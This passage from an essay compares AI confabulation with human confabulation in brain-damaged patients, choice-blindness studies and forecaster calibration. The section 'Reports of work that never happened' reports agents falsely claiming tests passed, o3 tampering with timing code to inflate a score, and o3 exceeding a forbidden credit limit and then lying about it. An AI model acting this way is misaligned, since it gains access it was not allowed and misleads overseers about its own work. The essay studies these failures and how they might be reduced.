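These models read only what the researchers had retrieved for them. A model that runs its own searches can search again with different words when a page doesn't help, and the figures don't measure this.

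A model also has to notice when a search has failed. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that would normally need a search, with the search tool unavailable, and counted the final replies that didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Users can't infer from the ratio alone how often to expect the failure, since a tenfold difference could separate 50% from 5% or 1% from 0.1%.

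### Reports of work that never happened

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, often end by reporting what they have done. A programming agent may write that it has fixed the error and that all the tests pass when it has run no tests. Such a report is specific, fluent and false, like an invented birthday. Lack of knowledge can explain the birthday but not the report, because the text the agent is continuing usually includes a record of its actions, and that record contains no test runs.

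The hidden-context view is one explanation. Programmers who write "all the tests pass" have nearly always run the tests, but a model that imitates their reports learns to end a repair with that sentence whether or not it has run them. Rewards could strengthen the habit if the grader judges the report rather than the work.

A check on the work itself can also reward the wrong thing. In one test before OpenAI released o3, the research organization METR asked the model to make a program run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the code that measured its score, for example by altering the timing functions so that the program appeared to take almost no time. Across all METR's tasks, it attempted such tricks about 1% of the time. A reward based on the measured speed would reinforce such tampering as readily as it would a faster program.

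Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a case closer to lying. It gave o3 a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit, although the true answer was in its own record of what it had done.

More recent models seem to misreport their own work less. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a set of programming tasks likely to draw out false reports about completed actions, available tools, checks or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions it uses in its products to discourage such reports, so users should see fewer of them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic's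 model also became more honest than its predecessor, especially when working as an agent.

An agent's false claims about its own work, such as saying it ran tests when it didn't, should be easier to train away than invented birthdays. A developer needs to know the right birthday to penalize a wrong one, but the agent's log already records whether it ran the tests. A program can check the agent's report against the log and reward the agent for correctly reporting that it ran none.

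## What human confabulation shows about feedback

Some patients with brain damage keep inventing things even though they have bodies, share their surroundings with the people they talk to, and have others to correct them. This counts against the text-only explanation of confabulation, which assumes that these three things keep people's claims accurate and notes that a language model has none of them in pretraining. The assumption fits everyday cases, such as an office worker who gets a meeting time wrong and soon finds an empty room or an annoyed colleague, but it doesn't explain why these patients continue to confabulate.

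### Patients who have bodies and get corrected

A lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking, can cause Korsakoff's syndrome, in which people lose much of their ability to form new memories. Some of them describe events that never happened. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, cites early reports of hospital patients who insisted that they had to organize a funeral or return to military duty. Doctors now see this behaviour more often after a burst aneurysm, a head injury or a brain infection. One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, believed that she worked at the clinic where she was being treated, and she kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her. Both women held on to their beliefs even though they didn't find the people they were looking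 for.

Moscovitch (1989) studied HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal lobe damage who had been married for more than 30 years. HW told an interviewer that he had been married for about four months, then that he had four children, the eldest aged 32. He laughed at the contradiction and, when asked how it was possible, said the children were adopted. Moscovitch calls such additions "secondary" confabulations, which explain away inconsistencies in earlier ones. GPT-4's invented factors of 9,677 served the same purpose.

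After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people deny that their left arm is paralysed. When a doctor asks them to raise it, they may say that they have just done so, or that their arthritis is bad today. In 1995 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered such patients a small prize for a task that needs one hand or a larger prize for one that needs two, such as tying a shoelace. They chose to tie the shoelace, failed, and chose it again. Many of these patients have also lost feeling in the arm or ignore everything to their left, so they may miss some of the evidence that it is paralysed, but it would be hard for them to miss that the shoelace was still untied.

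Split-brain patients have had epilepsy surgery that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. He then pointed to related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, but he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. His eyes had taken in the snow, but that information never reached the part of his brain that produced the explanation. This is the closest human case to the hidden-context view, since he stated a reason as confidently as someone who knew it.

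### Why false memories go unchecked

Memory loss alone doesn't make people confabulate. Many people with severe amnesia say they can't remember. Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* describes a "dual-lesion" hypothesis that confabulation requires frontal damage as well as amnesia. Frontal areas help check what people recall, and most modern accounts attribute confabulation to a failure of that checking.

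The neuropsychologists Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch think recall normally includes several checks. Gilboa's *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009) describes three: a fast, unconscious feeling that a memory is right, a slower conscious examination of it, and a decision about whether to act on it. Suppose someone asks HW how long he has been married, and "four months" comes to mind. A healthy person would probably feel at once that this was wrong. Someone without that feeling could still reject the answer by remembering his children's ages. HW did remember their ages, but he used them to build a story around the wrong answer.

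Marcia Johnson and colleagues emphasize how people judge where a memory came from. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives the example of wondering whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. On Johnson's account, people have to infer a memory's source because memories don't carry reliable labels for it. They go by what the memory is like, such as how much visual detail it has, and whether it fits with what else they know. A patient who infers the source badly may mistake something imagined for something that happened.

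Schnider thinks the decisive failure comes before conscious checking begins. He showed patients a long series of pictures and asked them to say when one had already appeared in that series. He later repeated the test with the same pictures, which by then all looked familiar. Healthy people rarely made mistakes, and amnesic patients who did not confabulate did as well as before. Patients who confused past and present wrongly claimed, more and more often, that a picture had already appeared in the current series. In healthy people, brain recordings showed a distinctive response to pictures that had appeared in an earlier series but not yet in the current one. This response came after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before recognition normally occurs.

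Schnider links this to extinction, the ability to learn that a signal no longer predicts a reward. In another experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others did, but had more trouble switching when the target stopped appearing on the expected face. If he is right, the psychiatrist's brain could no longer use the feedback from her empty consulting room.

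Schnider also reports that these patients may remember living through events they have only talked about. This is very close to self-delusion, and it happens in people who can see, move and act.

### Feedback that reduced confabulation

Feedback can still help when the checking system is damaged. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes a treatment for patients who had confabulated for at least three months. Their confabulations had caused frequent arguments, and they needed constant supervision. In each of nine sessions, a patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories and personal photographs, then tried to recall them. The therapist pointed out every mistake, showed the original item again, and told patients that not answering was better than guessing.

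Ten patients received the treatment over three weeks while ten others waited. Both groups took recall tests before and after this period, without feedback and with items not used in the treatment. The table shows the average number of each kind of response.

| Group | Time | Confabulations | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated | after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
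| Waiting | before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting | after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The treated patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before, so they did not improve by staying silent. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0.

The trial was small, the researchers did not assign patients at random, and they registered it only after they had the results. Patients also received practice and advice along with the feedback, so the trial can't isolate the effect of feedback. The trial excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, which rules out most people with Korsakoff's syndrome. Still, these patients had not improved during months of frequent arguments, in which others had presumably corrected them. Triviño and colleagues suspect that occasional correction can even strengthen a confabulation, and that feedback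 works when it covers every error and leaves no room for doubt.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, compare patients' confabulations with the errors of language models. They are psychiatric researchers, mostly at Groningen in the Netherlands. Both patients and models, they write, fill gaps with plausible material, and leading questions make both worse. They are careful to limit the likeness to behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, had already argued that "confabulation" was the better metaphor for what models do.

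Confabulation in patients and in language models differs more than the comparison suggests. De Boer and colleagues define human confabulation as filling gaps in memory, a view that the review *Confabulations (II)* considers outdated. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, when patients who confabulate about their own lives are asked what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975, they usually say they don't know, as most people would. However, one study found that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome did confabulate on questions of this kind. Language models readily confabulate when asked similar questions, such as a stranger's birthday. Gap-filling may therefore describe models better than it describes patients.

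Another difference is that the psychiatrist and the lawyer confabulated from real experience. The psychiatrist had treated patients and the lawyer had gone to court, but their confabulations put real parts of their lives in the wrong place or time. The same false belief could last for weeks. DeepSeek-V3 had no past experience of Adam Kalai's birthday to misplace, and it gave a new date at each attempt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy is closer to the human cases, because it attached a real paper to the wrong author.

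De Boer and colleagues also say that models have no built-in awareness of whether what they say is true, and that more advanced ones have only rudimentary self-monitoring. Their account underrates the internal signals of ignorance that researchers have found even in small models. A patient who confabulates has usually lost a working check on what they say, whereas a base model has a partial signal of its ignorance that training has not yet connected to the words "I don't know".

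They recommend having models check one another's answers, much as therapists encourage patients to ask whether other people hear the same voices. This could catch many errors, though models trained on similar text may share some of them. In the study by Triviño and colleagues, the benefit to patients carried over to new tests and, according to relatives, to daily life. By contrast, a second model's corrections don't change the first model's parameters unless developers use them for further training.

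### Healthy people who explain their choices

People without brain damage confabulate too. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. When asked for a reason, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their choices, so they give the usual reasons for such choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it explained how it had added two numbers by describing carrying the 1.

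In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen picture and asked why they had picked it. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other picture instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. One man said he had chosen a woman partly for her earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness. *The right face at the wrong place*, a later paper from the same group, uses it to challenge the idea that the brain routinely compares what people intended with what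 they got. If that comparison often fails, people will miss some of the feedback they get.

But participants may have noticed more than they said. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a computer with colour photographs. The 41 participants had five seconds to look at each supposed choice before explaining it, and they pointed out 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified more than 80% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people had never mentioned a swap, and nine said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

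With faces, as in the original study, the evidence was weaker. The 23 participants pointed out 60% of the swaps and later identified only 29% of the rest. Their pupils widened after swaps they didn't report, which Grassi and colleagues take as a sign of detection, but a pupil can respond to something a person hasn't consciously noticed. Choice blindness probably includes both real failures to notice and cases where people notice but are reluctant to contradict the experimenter. People who noticed the swap and answered anyway fit the rewarded-guessing view better than they fit an explanation based on lack of feedback.

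### When feedback makes people well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good human calibration. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was close for most other probabilities too. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day, in numbers, and soon find out whether it rained.

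Doctors did far worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. When they put the chance that a patient with a cough had pneumonia close to 90%, only about 20% of those patients had it. In ordinary practice, a doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient who goes home and gets better. Political experts wait even longer for results and can often dispute them. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them, and about 15% of the events they called impossible happened.

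These groups differ in more than their feedback. Rain is easier to predict than politics, and a doctor may exaggerate a risk because missing pneumonia is dangerous. Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. After Murphy and Harald Daan gave Dutch forecasters feedback on a year of probability forecasts, the next year's forecasts were more reliable, although the study had no comparison group. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained volunteers on general-knowledge questions and reported their calibration to them after every 200. Nearly all the improvement came after the first report, and it carried over only modestly to other tasks. Small language models trained to report honest confidence showed a similar limit.

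In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must contain regular, usable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting often meets both conditions, while picking individual shares does not. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

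Birthdays don't meet the first condition, because nothing about a stranger reveals the date. Feedback therefore can't improve anyone's guesses, but it can show people how unreliable those guesses are. Someone who guessed the birthdays of 50 strangers and heard the right date each time would probably get all 50 wrong and stop claiming to know. This matters because confabulation depends on people's confidence as well as their answers.

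### Learning from words alone

People learn most names, dates and titles from words, which philosophers call learning by testimony. Even your own birthday is something you were told or read on a certificate. If learning about a subject only through words made people invent facts about it, they would invent birthdays and book titles as freely as models do, but they usually say they don't know. A human reader has no more sensory contact with an obscure chemist's birthday than a model has, so lack of contact can't be enough to make a model invent one.

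People sometimes give an opinion on something they know nothing about. In a survey around Cincinnati in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. When the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on it, a tenth or fewer gave one. Their answers, like those of the models that Kalai and colleagues tested, depended heavily on whether the question made it acceptable not to answer.

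A defender of the text-only explanation can reply that people had to learn this restraint. Children who make things up get caught, teachers mark their answers wrong, and adults who bluff lose their friends' trust. On this view, a person who learns a fact from a book has already spent years finding out what happens after a bad guess.

Research on children gives the reply some support. When Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as whether milk is bigger than water, nearly all of them gave an answer. But Amanda Waterman and colleagues later found that children of about this age mostly did so when the question called for a yes or no. When a nonsensical question was open-ended, they usually said they didn't know or didn't understand. Either they had learned restraint by age five, or some restraint develops without much correction. A proper test would follow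 children who received different amounts of correction, which neither study did.

Even if the reply is right, it defends only part of the text-only explanation. The claim that statements need support from the senses is still weak, since people handle facts from books well and HW's senses did not stop him from getting facts about his marriage wrong. The claim about correction holds in a narrower form, which is that learners need to find out which of their own answers are wrong and be able to act on that information. Pretraining does not test a model's own answers in this way, although its text contains many corrections of other people's answers.

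A learner can get this kind of feedback entirely through text. A student on a correspondence course might never meet the teacher, but gets their own answers back in the post, marked. By reading only other students' marked papers, the student would learn the same facts but not which questions they can't answer themselves.
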